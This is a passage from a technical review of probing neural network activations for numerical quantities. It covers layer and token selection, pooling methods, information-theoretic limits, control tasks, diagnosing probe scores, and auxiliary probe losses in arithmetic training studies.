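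Shkolnikov reported R² values for hands from the layers and probe settings with the best test scores, then checked them with nested cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside a tenth of the data for scoring and makes the choices using the rest. For the five best image models, R² changed by no more than 0.006. Three of those five scores rose slightly, so some of the differences must come from using different splits. For DINOv2, R² fell from 0.523 to 0.494. The test set had 1,600 images, which helped keep the inflation from choosing on test scores small.

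*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) used a larger search. The researchers probed Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a language model trained to forecast news events, to predict whether each of its forecasts would turn out right. They tried 756 combinations of 36 layers, seven points in the model's reasoning and three ways of combining tokens. They compared all the combinations on the test questions and reported their main result for the best-scoring one on the same questions. The test set had 3,020 forecasts from only 302 questions, so the scores are noisier than the number of forecasts suggests.

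Other results make it unlikely that the finding was luck. Scores were good across a broad band of layers, from about 18 to 24. On the test questions, the probe's confidence differed from the true success rate by an average of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence, and the probe was also closer on two other question sets. The researchers repeated the experiment on two GLM models, this time choosing the layer on validation data, and the probes again beat the stated confidence.

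Choosing a layer that suits one method can also bias a comparison between methods. *POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 ways of combining tokens and avoided this problem by using the simplest one, a plain average, to choose each model's layer on training data. The methods ranked almost the same at the other layers tested, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 0.99.

### Reading one position, all positions or a learned mixture

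If the right position is unknown or changes from input to input, a probe can read many positions at once. Pooling turns the activations h₁ … h_N at N tokens into one vector z, and a linear probe then predicts w·z + b. The most common methods are:

- **Last token:** z = h_N.
- **Mean:** z = (1/N) Σₜ hₜ.
- **Attention:** z = Σₜ aₜhₜ, where aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) ÷ Σₛ exp(q·hₛ).

In attention pooling, the vector q is trained together with w and b. The weights aₜ are positive and add up to 1. This attention is part of the probe, and the model stays frozen.

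The last token's activations can hold information from anywhere in the text, but only what the model has copied there by the chosen layer. In the word problems, the model did not copy the operands there until layer 40.

#### What averaging does to a number

With mean pooling, a linear probe's prediction is the average of the predictions it would make at each token:

w·z + b = (1/N) Σₜ (w·hₜ + b).

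Averaging across token positions makes it hard to recover a particular quantity. In the problem about Janet's ducks, a probe that reads each number's size would average its readouts for 16, 3, 4 and 2 with its readouts for all the other words. It can isolate the 16 only if the model represents that number's role in a way that a weighted sum can separate from the others.

Averaging also dilutes a value carried by a single token. If one token out of 50 carries the value, averaging divides the signal by 50 but independent noise by only √50, or about 7, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about 7 times lower than at that token. If all 50 tokens carry the same value, averaging makes the ratio about 7 times higher.

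Averaging activations over tokens can also make text length a confounder. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found this when comparing average activations for a claim followed by "Yes" with those for the same claim followed by "No". Activations at the earlier tokens can't depend on the final word, so they are identical and cancel out. This leaves the difference at the last token divided by the text's length, so longer claims get a weaker signal. On one dataset, removing the division lowered the share of claims that the probe called true from 66% to 55%.

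#### What an attention probe can learn

If q is zero, every token gets the same weight and attention pooling equals mean pooling. *ReLope* (2026) starts its attention probe close to this point and lets training shift the weights. Suppose one of 50 tokens holds the value, and after training its score q·h is 5 higher than each of the others. Its weight is then e⁵ ÷ (e⁵ + 49) = 0.75, compared with 0.02 in a plain average. Because the scores depend on the activations, the probe can find the value at token 12 in one input and at token 40 in the next.

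But the weights also make the probe nonlinear and add more parameters to learn. The probe could therefore score better than mean pooling because of this extra flexibility, because it finds the right tokens, or both.

#### Head pose and cropped objects

Shkolnikov compared mean and attention pooling on an actual quantity, the direction of a person's head. The test images showed four people who were not in the training data. With DINOv2, attention pooling raised the average R² from 0.532 to 0.892:

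| Head movement | Mean pooling, R² | Attention pooling, R² |
|---|---|---|
| Turning left or right (yaw) | 0.668 | 0.958 |
| Nodding (pitch) | 0.874 | 0.940 |
| Tilting sideways (roll) | 0.052 | 0.779 |
| Average | 0.532 | 0.892 |

About two thirds of the gain came from roll, which the mean-pooled probe could barely recover. Someone who tried only mean pooling might have concluded that DINOv2 does not encode roll. Two other image models improved by 0.23 and 0.33 on average.

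For the orientation of household objects, attention pooling changed R² by between −0.06 and 0, from about 0.70. Shkolnikov attributes the difference between heads and objects to how the pictures are framed. The head pictures are loosely framed, so many image patches show only background, and averaging mixes them with the patches that show the face. The object pictures are tightly cropped, so nearly every patch shows part of the object and averaging loses little.

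To test this, Shkolnikov removed the 100 patches with the largest activations from another image model, DINOv3. R² fell by 0.126 for heads and by 0.003 for objects. However, removing 100 random patches lowered it by almost as much for heads (0.107) and by 0.040 for objects. The experiment fits the explanation for objects, where no particular patches seem essential, but it is weak evidence that head pose is concentrated in the patches with the largest activations.

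Two other details could have widened the contrast. The object experiment used only 900 images, compared with more than 15,000 for heads, so an attention probe had less data to learn its weights from. Shkolnikov also used the test data to decide when to stop training the attention probes, which makes 0.892 somewhat optimistic but is unlikely to account for a gain of 0.36.

#### Comparisons that concern categories

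Most other comparisons of pooling methods use classification probes, and the best method varies with the task. *POOLBENCH* tested whether probes could detect 17 properties of text, such as an academic tone or hedging, in three language models. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best method, which combines windows of tokens, averaged 0.780, compared with 0.764 for the last token. On properties of medium difficulty, the gap was 0.04 to 0.11. One property was "numerical precision", but this is a feature of the writing, and the probes did not recover any numbers.

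*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) also tried max pooling, which keeps the highest value of each activation entry across all tokens. Max pooling worked best for detecting social and governance topics, while the last token worked best for environmental topics. Max pooling preserves a signal that is strong at only a few tokens, but it is sensitive to outliers.

*Pool Me Wisely* (2025) found that the last token was much better than an average over tokens for predicting the next token. Across five language models, the correct token was among the top ten guesses 82 to 91% of the time with the last token and 38 to 61% with the average. This is expected, since language models learn to predict the next token at that position. *ReLope* tested predictions of whether a model had correctly answered a question about an image, and the last token was the best single position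 there too.

Sarfati and colleagues added covariance pooling, which records how pairs of features vary together across tokens:

Z = (1/N) (XL)ᵀ(XR).

Each row of X is the activation at one token, and L and R are learned matrices that reduce it to a few features. The probe predicts from a weighted sum of the entries of Z. On the news forecasts, covariance and attention pooling separated right from wrong forecasts about equally well, but the attention probes were overconfident. The best method differed between models. With GLM-4.7-Flash, covariance pooling reached an AUROC of 0.790 and mean pooling reached 0.768. The main probe for GLM-4.5-Air used attention pooling and reached 0.783.

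These results are a poor guide to reading numbers. Averaging over tokens can strengthen the signal for an academic tone, which shows in most of a passage's words, but it dilutes the signal for an operand or a carry, which may be readable at only one or two tokens. When the task makes those tokens easy to identify, reading them directly avoids this dilution and keeps the probe linear.

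## Checking what a low or a high probe score means

Even at the right layer and token, a probe can miss a number that is there or output one that the model never computed. The second problem is hard to avoid because activations retain so much of the input. If every prompt produces a different activation, the activation identifies the prompt, and a strong enough probe can output anything that follows from the prompt. From the activation at "=" in "2 + 3 × 3 =", such a probe could output 11, or it could join the digits 2, 3 and 3 and output the 233rd prime number. Calling a number recoverable therefore means little unless the researcher says what kind of probe recovered it.

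### Why a perfect probe would find everything

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. They measured what activations R reveal about a target T by their mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the target in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has the activations. The proof has two steps:

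1. The model computes R from the text S, and no computation can add information about T. So I(T; R) is at most I(T; S).
2. If different texts always produce different activations, a function exists that turns R back into S. By the same rule, I(T; S) is at most I(T; R).

The two are therefore equal, so the activations contain exactly as much information about the target as the text does. The proof also holds for an untrained model.

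A probe's average error, measured in bits, can't fall below H(T | R). Each probe therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest error gives the tightest one. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex. They also reject the question of whether a probe reads information or learns the task, because their framework doesn't distinguish between the two.

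The researchers' own probes were far from perfect. They trained deep networks to predict each word's part of speech in 11 languages, using activations from BERT, an older Google language model, or vectors from fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. In English, uncertainty about a word's part of speech started at 3.61 bits. The fastText probe reduced it to 0.39 bits and the BERT probe to 0.23. BERT's activations also identify the word, so in theory they can't be less informative than its fixed vector. Yet in six of the 11 languages, the estimate of how much information they carry about part of speech was lower for BERT than for fastText. The researchers blame limited training data and suggest that future work should define how easy information is to extract.

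### Usable information

They name one possible exception to the lack of such a definition. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from an encrypted message. It contains everything about the sender's plans, but someone who can't break the cipher learns nothing from it. The amount of usable information therefore depends on a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes:

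usable information from X to Y = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Here H_V(Y) is the lowest average error that any predictor in V can achieve without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it can achieve with X. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference between the two is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, processing X can increase this difference, as decrypting a message does. A layer can therefore make a number more usable to a linear probe without adding mutual information.

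R² is a special case. If each predictor in V outputs a normal distribution with a fixed variance of ½, centered on its prediction, which is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, then its error on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability density at the true value y. This equals (y − prediction)² plus a constant.

1. Without the activation, the best prediction is the mean, and the average error is the variance of y plus the constant.
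2. With the activation, the average error is the best linear probe's mean squared error plus the same constant.
3. The difference is the variance minus the mean squared error, which equals R² × the variance.

For numbers stored on a circle, an R² of 0.61 correctly measures what a linear probe can use, and an angle readout's perfect score is also correct. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear code can have high total information but low usable information.

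The definition assumes the best predictor in the family, but a researcher has to find that predictor from limited data. Xu and colleagues proved a bound on the resulting error. The bound grows with the complexity of the family and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. Researchers should therefore report the number of training examples and the type of probe with each probe score.

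### Control tasks and selectivity

Another approach is to measure how much a probe can learn without any help from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing which one belongs to which word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. For the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, the results were:

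| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network's extra 0.1 points could easily come from memorization. Dropout, a common way to restrain networks by switching off random entries during training, did not reliably help. Selectivity also matters when comparing layers. ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's lead may only mean that the probe could identify words more easily there.

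For numbers, the equivalent is to give each integer a random target value that stays the same across prompts. This is informative only if the same integers appear in the training and test data. If they don't, no probe can predict new integers' random targets, and the split already prevents memorization from helping.

A control can also shuffle labels only among examples that share a feature, to test whether a probe relies on that feature alone. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well by recognizing position alone. One control therefore shuffled labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main results scored higher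 than this control, by an average AUROC difference of about 0.28 with a Llama model and 0.26 with a Qwen model. In arithmetic, a researcher could shuffle answers only among problems with the same number of digits, to check that a probe detects more than length.

Pimentel and colleagues object that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes by selectivity favors those that are bad at memorizing. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, which would have made it the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments pointed to the opposite. A score on random tags can be attributed to the probe alone only if the activations can't encode those tags, and the paper questions that assumption.

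Two papers offer alternatives to random labels. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomizing the activations is an equivalent control. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Memorization makes the message longer, so the method needs no separate tuning for selectivity.

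Selectivity works better as a warning than as a way to choose a probe. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that when selectivity is low, researchers can't tell whether the probe exploited spurious features.

### Finding the cause of a low score

A low score has six common causes. Checking them in the order below makes sense because the early ones are easy to test and can be mistaken for the later ones.

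#### Too few examples

Suppose a linear probe has 2,000 training examples and each activation has 4,096 entries. To fit the labels exactly, the weights must satisfy Hw = y, where each row of H is one activation. That is 2,000 equations with 4,096 unknowns. As long as no row of H is a weighted sum of the others, there is a solution for any labels y, and the one with the smallest weights is

w = Hᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹y.

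Multiplying the probe's weights by H gives HHᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹y = y, so the probe reproduces all 2,000 labels even if they are random, and its training R² is 1. If the labels are random and the activations are normally distributed with the same variance in every direction, its R² on new data is about −0.95, because its predictions vary almost as much as the labels but are unrelated to them.

The same shortage can also lower the probe's score when the activations do encode the number. Suppose one direction stores the number perfectly. The smallest-weight solution can recover only the part of that direction within the span of the 2,000 training activations. Under the same assumption about the activations, the expected R² on new data is 2,000 ÷ 4,096 = 0.49. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the actual R² could be far higher or lower.

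A training score far above the held-out score suggests that the probe is overfitting. To check, one can refit the probe on 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples. If the held-out score is still rising, the probe needs more data, a stronger ridge penalty or fewer input directions.

#### A badly scaled target

Suppose an activation stores a number's logarithm exactly, and the numbers run from 10 to 10 billion, spread evenly on the logarithmic scale. A linear probe for the logarithm has an R² of 1, but one for the number itself has an R² of 0.26, however many examples it is trained on, because a straight line poorly fits a curve that stays near zero for most of its length and then rises steeply.

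This problem lowers the training score as well as the test score, unlike a shortage of data. It is obvious in a plot of predictions against true values, and refitting the probe on the logarithms of those values takes seconds.

#### The wrong layer or position

The number may be readable somewhere else, as the operands are in Qu and Gomes's word problems. The grid search from the previous section tests for this, provided each probe in the grid has enough data and a suitable target.

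#### A nonlinear code

If the linear probe has plenty of examples and its training and held-out scores are equally low, the number may be stored in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. Errors that rise and fall regularly as the number increases suggest that it is encoded as a circle or a set of waves.

It is best to try probes with a specific shape, such as a circular probe or one that scores each digit separately, before a general neural network, which needs more data.

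#### Different directions in different contexts

A model might store amounts along one direction, with a positive sign for income and a negative sign for debts. If both groups are equally large and have the same spread around an average of zero, the positive and negative correlations cancel, and a linear probe trained on both groups has an R² of 0. Separate probes for income and debts would each have an R² of 1. Adding group membership as an input to the single probe wouldn't help, because a linear probe can't multiply it by the activation.

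Fitting a separate probe for each context reveals the problem but leaves each probe with fewer examples. Testing each probe on the other context is not enough, because both probes can fail that test even when a single probe trained on both contexts works well, as it did for scientific notation.

#### A value the model never computed

A low probe score supports the conclusion that the value is missing from the activations only after ruling out other explanations. This conclusion also needs a positive control, in which the same kind of probe, trained on the same amount of data, reads some other value from the same activations. It also helps to change the task so that the model needs the missing value, and see whether the value then appears.

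### Two raw probes that failed

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) ran most of these checks in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*. They trained small transformers from scratch to add three-digit numbers with the digits reversed, so 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. Because the units come first, a model can work out each digit of the answer without knowing the later ones. Some models wrote the answer one digit at a time, and others as a single token.

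The researchers probed every layer at the equals sign. In the models that wrote single digits, linear probes could read the units digit, which comes next. In the last layer, the probes read the tens digit with 11 to 12% accuracy and the hundreds digit with 10 to 18%, compared with 10% for guessing. These models still solved 98.6 to 100% of the problems.

A shortage of data is an unlikely cause of the low scores, because the probes had 4,000 training examples for activations with only 256 entries. The scale of the target is also an unlikely cause, because the probes treated the digits as ten classes. The form of the probe probably isn't the cause either, since a network with 64 hidden units and a circular probe both gave broadly similar results. In the models that wrote the whole answer as one token, all three digits were readable by the last layer.

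Baeumel and colleagues argue that a model computes what its training rewards at each position, which here is only the next token. To test this, they trained new models with the digits in the normal order, where the first digit of the answer can depend on carries from the later ones. The linear probes' accuracy for the second digit rose from 11% to 29% in models that also read numbers digit by digit, and from 12% to 69% in models that read them whole. For the third digit, it rose from 10% to 13% and from 18% to 56%, respectively. The probes recovered the later digits more accurately when the first digit could depend on them, which makes it much more plausible that the original models hadn't computed them yet.

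The one exception was the models that read whole numbers but wrote single digits. The small network read the tens and hundreds digits better than chance in two of their middle layers, but not in the last layer. The researchers think the probe was partly doing the addition itself. Running it on an untrained copy of the model could test this.

The whole-number models also show that one failed probe is weak evidence that the information is missing. When these models both read and wrote numbers whole, the circular probe could not recover their digits, although the models got the units digit right 86% of the time. A small network recovered that digit much better than a linear probe did, probably because the models encode it in a way that is neither linear nor circular.

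The second failure is harder to interpret. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, probed two versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on additions of two, four and six digits. One had only gone through supervised fine-tuning, while the other had completed all post-training, including reinforcement learning. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes at the last token of the prompt, averaged over columns and layers.

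| Target | Most common class (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | After all post-training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry into a column | 57.3 | 71.1 | 73.8 |
| Carry out of a column | 54.8 | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| Digit of the answer | 25.2 | 22.8 | 22.7 |

The carries were readable, but the probes for the digit did worse than always guessing the most common digit. Even the best layer reached only 25.9%.

These results don't show that the digits were missing. Each activation has 4,096 entries, but the first version had only 192 training problems and the second had 125. Only six-digit numbers have a fifth and sixth column, so the probes for those columns had at most 17 training problems in the second version. A ten-way choice also needs more data than a yes-or-no choice.

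The probe may also have been applied at the wrong position. The prompt called for step-by-step reasoning, and Qu and Gomes found that probes just before such reasoning began performed close to chance. When Dalton asked for only the answer, the two versions were right in 79% and 87% of completed responses. Probing with that answer-only prompt and a few thousand examples would be a much stronger test.

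The better scores for carries may not show that the model computed them either. A column always produces a carry if its two digits add up to 10 or more, and never does if they add up to 8 or less. A probe that can read the two digits even roughly could therefore predict most carries by adding the digits itself. Comparing its score with the score from always guessing the most common class can't rule this out.

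### Checking a high score

#### Shuffled labels

The control that takes the least work is to shuffle the training labels at random, refit the probe and score it on the held-out data. This shows what scores the procedure produces when the activations and labels are unrelated. Each shuffle should repeat every step that led to the original score, including the choice of layer. If the real score beats the scores from all of 199 shuffles, its p-value is 1 in 200.

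Passing this test rules out luck, but it doesn't show that the model learned anything, because a probe trained on the text itself can pass just as easily.

#### Raw inputs and untrained networks

In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) trained transformers to compute one step of the Collatz sequence. The model reads a number n and writes T(n), which is n/2 if n is even and 3n + 1 if n is odd. In the probing experiment, the model read and wrote numbers in base 8.

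Linear classifiers then predicted properties of n and T(n) from the activations of the encoder, the part of the model that reads the input. For comparison, Gomezjurado Gonzalez fitted the same classifiers to the raw input, with a separate entry for each possible digit at each position, and to the activations of an untrained encoder with random weights.

| Source of the features | Remainder of n after division by 16 | Leading digit of T(n) |
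|---|---|---|
| Raw digits | 1.000 | 0.607 |
| Untrained encoder | 1.000 | 0.852 |
| Encoder after 2,000 training steps | 1.000 | 0.939 |
| Encoder after 160,000 training steps | 1.000 | 0.995 |

The scores for the remainder after division by 16 are perfect because the remainder is easy to read from any representation that keeps the last two base-8 digits separate. It equals the last digit, plus 8 if the digit before it is odd. For example, 173 is 255 in base 8 (2 × 64 + 5 × 8 + 5), so its remainder is 5 + 8 = 13. A classifier trained on random labels scored at chance on every representation, so that control alone would not have revealed why the remainder scores were perfect.

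For the leading digit of T(n), which depends on several input digits, training raised the probe score 14 points above that of an untrained encoder. The trained encoder's 39-point lead over the raw digits overstates the effect of training, because even an untrained encoder mixes the digits nonlinearly, which gives a linear classifier more useful features.

A high probe score can appear long before the model can do the task. The classifier reached 0.939 after 2,000 steps, but the model did not solve new problems reliably until about step 44,000.

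The same thing happened with Pythia-160M, a small language model. With random weights, probes on its activations had perfect accuracy for the last digit and 0.73 to 0.94 for the remainder after division by 16 and the last digit of T(n). After pretraining, accuracy for those two was also perfect.

If a probe ties with a baseline, its score isn't evidence that the model learned to compute the remainder. The remainder may still be present in the activations, and the trained model may still use it. A researcher who only wants to extract the remainder can use the probe as it is.

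A stricter version of the input-only baseline measures how much better the probe does with the raw input and the activation together than with the raw input alone. For the remainder, this improvement would be zero. The improvement estimates the conditional form of usable information, which *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* describes as the information usable beyond another variable.

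#### New values and new formats

If the same numbers appear in the training and test prompts, a probe can score well by recognizing them. Splitting the data by number, as several studies in earlier sections did, prevents this. For a sum, the split should keep some operands and some answers out of training.

Even a probe that works on new values may depend on the format of the text. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave versions of the open model OLMo 3 a list of nine numbered sentences and added a vector to the activations of one sentence. A linear probe at a later token had to output the number of the altered sentence, which guessing would get right 11.1% of the time.

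The probe beat chance even in an untrained network. With a strong injection, it was right 37.2% of the time before any training, compared with 11.3% for shuffled labels. Attention spreads the disturbance to later tokens even when the weights have learned nothing. After training on 8.4 billion tokens, a small part of the full pretraining, the probe was right 98.3% of the time.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained probes on three random-weight networks, froze the probes and tested them on new numbered sentences. The probes were right 20.6–28.9% of the time. When the researchers removed the numbering from the same sentences, accuracy dropped to 11.1–12.2%, which is essentially chance.

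The failed transfer to unnumbered text doesn't show that the probes relied on the numbering, because removing it also shortened the input, which moved every sentence and changed its distance from the probe. Rubin and colleagues note that the failure doesn't show that the information was missing either. Replacing the numbering with neutral text of the same length would separate its effect from that of position. Training a new probe on the unnumbered text would show whether the information is still there in another form.

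Their study also shows why a control's measured score matters more than its theoretical one. With no injection, and so nothing to find, a probe on the pretrained model scored 14.3% just after the list and 14.1% after another 256 tokens. The researchers could not explain this. With strong injections, the probe scored 14.3 to 14.8% at the later position, which looks like a weak signal compared with the theoretical 11.1% but not compared with the measured 14.1%.

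#### Correlated quantities

A probe may also pick up something that only tends to accompany the target. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of grammatical categories, which a probe can often predict from the word's identity. A probe for prices could similarly rely on the number of digits or the type of product.

The researchers solve this by reversing the direction of the probe. They use ridge regression to predict the activations from known features, such as word identity and grammatical category. They then remove one feature, refit the regression and measure how much more of the activations' variance goes unexplained. For a price, the features might be its logarithm, digit count and product type. If removing the logarithm makes no difference, the activations may reflect only the other two.

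This method also allows comparisons between different targets, which ordinary probe scores do not. In wav2vec2, a speech model, linear probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. According to Shen and colleagues, we can't tell from these figures which of the two shapes the activations more. By the same reasoning, a higher R² for an operand than for the sum doesn't mean that the operand takes up more of the activation.

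### From symptom to next test

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| High training score, low held-out score | Too few examples | Add data or strengthen the penalty |
| Predictions bend away from the true values | Badly scaled target | Refit on the logarithm |
| Low score at one layer or token only | Wrong place | Search the full grid |
| Equally low training and held-out scores despite ample data | Nonlinear code | Try circular, wave or digit probes |
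| Good score within each context, poor score overall | Different directions | Fit one probe per context |
| All probes fail, but they can read other values | Value not computed | Change the task so that the model needs the value |
| Shuffled labels score above chance | Flawed procedure or wrong chance level | Check the split and the choice of layer |
| Raw input or untrained network scores as high | Target is easy to read from the input | Choose a target that combines several parts of the input |
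| High score on familiar numbers, low score on new ones | Memorization | Train on more distinct numbers or use a smaller probe |
| High score in one format, low score in another | Format cue or a different code | Refit on the new format |

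## Training the model with a loss at the positions that should hold the value

If no probe can read a value at the position where a task requires it, a researcher can train the model to hold it there. The usual method is to attach a small probe to the chosen activation and add the probe's error to the training loss. With this method, a small transformer that had failed at long multiplication learned to get 99% of products right, and several larger models became somewhat better at comparing numbers. Most researchers tested only the models' answers, so there is much less evidence about how the activations changed.

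### How a probe's error can train the model

The method has four steps.

1. Choose an intermediate quantity that the answer depends on and whose true value is known for every training example.
2. Find the position where it must be ready. For a carry, this is the position from which the model writes the digit that the carry affects.
3. Attach a probe head there, a small predictor (usually linear) that learns together with the model.
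4. Train the model and the probe head to minimize

total loss = ordinary loss + β × probe head's error.

The ordinary loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. β sets the weight of the added term, an auxiliary loss. After training, the researcher can discard the probe head, because the model produces its answers in the usual way.

Training lowers a loss by moving each weight against its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. Suppose the probe head reads the activation h and predicts z = w·h + b = 7, while the true value y is 10. The squared error is 9, and its gradient with respect to h is 2(z − y)w = −6w. Training therefore adjusts the model to move h in the direction of w, which raises the prediction. If the model were frozen, only w and b would change.

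The gradient reaches earlier layers through the residual stream, where every layer that has added to the activation receives a share.

Earlier positions receive it through attention. An attention head outputs a weighted sum a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where vₛ is the content it copies from position s and aₛ is the share of its attention that goes there. If g is the gradient with respect to this output, then

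- the gradient for the content vₛ is aₛg,
- the gradient for the score that determines aₛ is aₛ g·(vₛ − output).

Training increases attention to positions whose content would reduce the probe's error, and also changes what earlier layers store at those positions. Layers after the probe head get no gradient from this error, so only the ordinary loss trains them to use the value.

#### Why the finished model needs a fresh probe

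Training with this loss changes the model's weights, so even if a probe can read a carry from the trained model, the original model may never have computed it.

Probes fitted before the training can also go out of date. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a probe fitted before a model was trained on coding tasks lost more accuracy during that training than probes refitted at each stage. The attached probe head has the opposite problem, because the model has adapted to that particular head.

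A fair test is to fit a new probe to the finished model's activations and score it on new numbers, with the same controls as for a frozen model. This takes little time; Baeumel and colleagues fitted 720 probes to their addition models at about one minute each.

### Running sums in long multiplication

Bai and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers. They wrote every number with the units digit first, so that the model could produce the answer in the order of long multiplication. If aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the units digit a₀ or b₀, then column k of the calculation is

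- sₖ = the sum of all products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k,
- ĉₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁, where rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the column before,
- digit cₖ = the remainder of ĉₖ after division by 10,
- carry rₖ = ĉₖ ÷ 10, rounded down.

Bai and colleagues call ĉₖ the running sum. It is the column total from the first section. For 12 × 34, the running sums are 8, 10 and 4, starting from the units column, so the digits are 8, 0 and 4 and the product is 408. With four-digit numbers, the running sum in the thousands column can reach 350. The thousands digit depends on ten digit products, four directly and six through carries.

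#### The model that failed

The main model had two layers with four attention heads each. After ordinary training on 80,800 problems, it got about 1% of products right, and it did no better after 60 passes through the data than after 13. A model with 12 layers and eight heads per layer also stayed at about 1%.

The small model got about 81% of individual digits right, but on average one and a half of the eight digits were wrong, enough to make nearly every answer wrong. It learned the first two digits and the last one quickly, and eventually the third. It never learned the fourth through seventh, even when they were the only remaining source of loss.

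To see which input digits the model used, Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time and measured the effect on each answer digit. In the failing model, some input digits that should affect the middle digits of the answer had no effect on them. The researchers concluded that training had got stuck in a local optimum, a solution that no small change to the weights improves.

#### The model trained on disappearing steps

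The same two-layer architecture reached 100% with a method called implicit chain-of-thought. At first, the training text contained the written steps of each calculation. The researchers then removed eight tokens from the start of the steps after every pass through the data, until only the question and answer were left.

The researchers fitted linear probes for the running sum to both models, reading the second layer after attention and before the feed-forward block. For the columns from hundreds to millions, the probes' mean absolute error was much lower in the successful model than in the failing one. According to the University of Chicago's news article about the study, *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, the researchers could decode running sums from the successful model but not from the other. This claims slightly more than the experiment shows, because the experiment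 used only linear probes at one point in the network.

The successful model had not simply memorized running sums from its training text. The written steps for 12 × 34 contain 48, 360 and their total, 408, but not the running sums for each column, which are 8, 10 and 4.

#### The model trained with a running-sum loss

Bai and colleagues then returned to ordinary training without written steps and added two linear probe heads. Each one read the output u of one attention head in the second layer and predicted the running sum at every answer digit. The auxiliary loss was

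average of (w·u − ĉₖ)² over the two heads and the eight digits.

With this addition, the two-layer model reached 99% accuracy. It again learned the outer digits first, but this time it also learned the middle ones, ending with the sixth digit from the right.

The choice of attention outputs probably matters because they contain only what the attention heads have collected. The error can therefore fall only if those heads attend to the right digits or stored products. In the model trained on disappearing steps, first-layer attention heads each attended to one pair of digits and stored information about their product at an intermediate position. The second layer collected these products when the calculation required them. The model with the auxiliary loss developed a similar pattern, and one of its heads attended to all the required digits at once.

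The model must still learn to produce the answer's digits through the ordinary loss, because the auxiliary loss does not supply them. In the thousands column, running sums have a standard deviation of a little over 40, so a probe head with an R² of 0.99 would still be off by about 4, and the model needs the exact value to get the last digit.

Bai and colleagues compared this model's attention patterns with those of the other two, but did not report fitting a new probe to it. The running sum is very likely readable where they trained the model to hold it, but the study doesn't show how precisely it can be read there, or whether it can be read elsewhere. Training with a different target, such as shuffled running sums, would have shown how much of the improvement depends on the running sum itself.

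### Fine-tuning models to compare numbers

Yuchi and colleagues applied the same idea to pretrained models. Probes on the frozen models had identified the larger of two numbers far more often than the models' own answers did, so the team fine-tuned seven models to pick the larger number, with and without a comparison probe's error as an auxiliary loss.

They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a weight matrix W fixed and trains a small addition to it:

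new matrix = W + 2BA.

In this setup, A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns. In Llama-2-7B, W has 16.8 million weights, while A and B together have about 131,000. Yuchi and colleagues trained an A and a B for two of the matrices in each attention block, which comes to about 0.12% as many weights as the model has. The original weights stay fixed, but the additions change the activations, so the fine-tuned model is not frozen.

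The researchers first fitted the comparison probe in the usual way, then trained it together with the model for three passes through 8,000 questions. They tried many settings and kept those that gave the most accurate answers on validation data. Of the 14 probe loss weights they tried between 0 and 100, 0.02 worked best, and the best place for the probe was 90% of the way through the layers.

Average accuracy was 57.33% before fine-tuning, 91.61% after ordinary fine-tuning and 94.83% with the probe loss. The probe loss therefore added 3.22 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning, although the abstract calls this a 3.22% improvement "over base models". The total gain over the base models is 37.5 points, most of it from ordinary fine-tuning.

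| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | With probe loss (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 84.06 | 95.19 | +11.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 95.69 | 99.31 | +3.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 86.69 | 89.69 | +3.00 |
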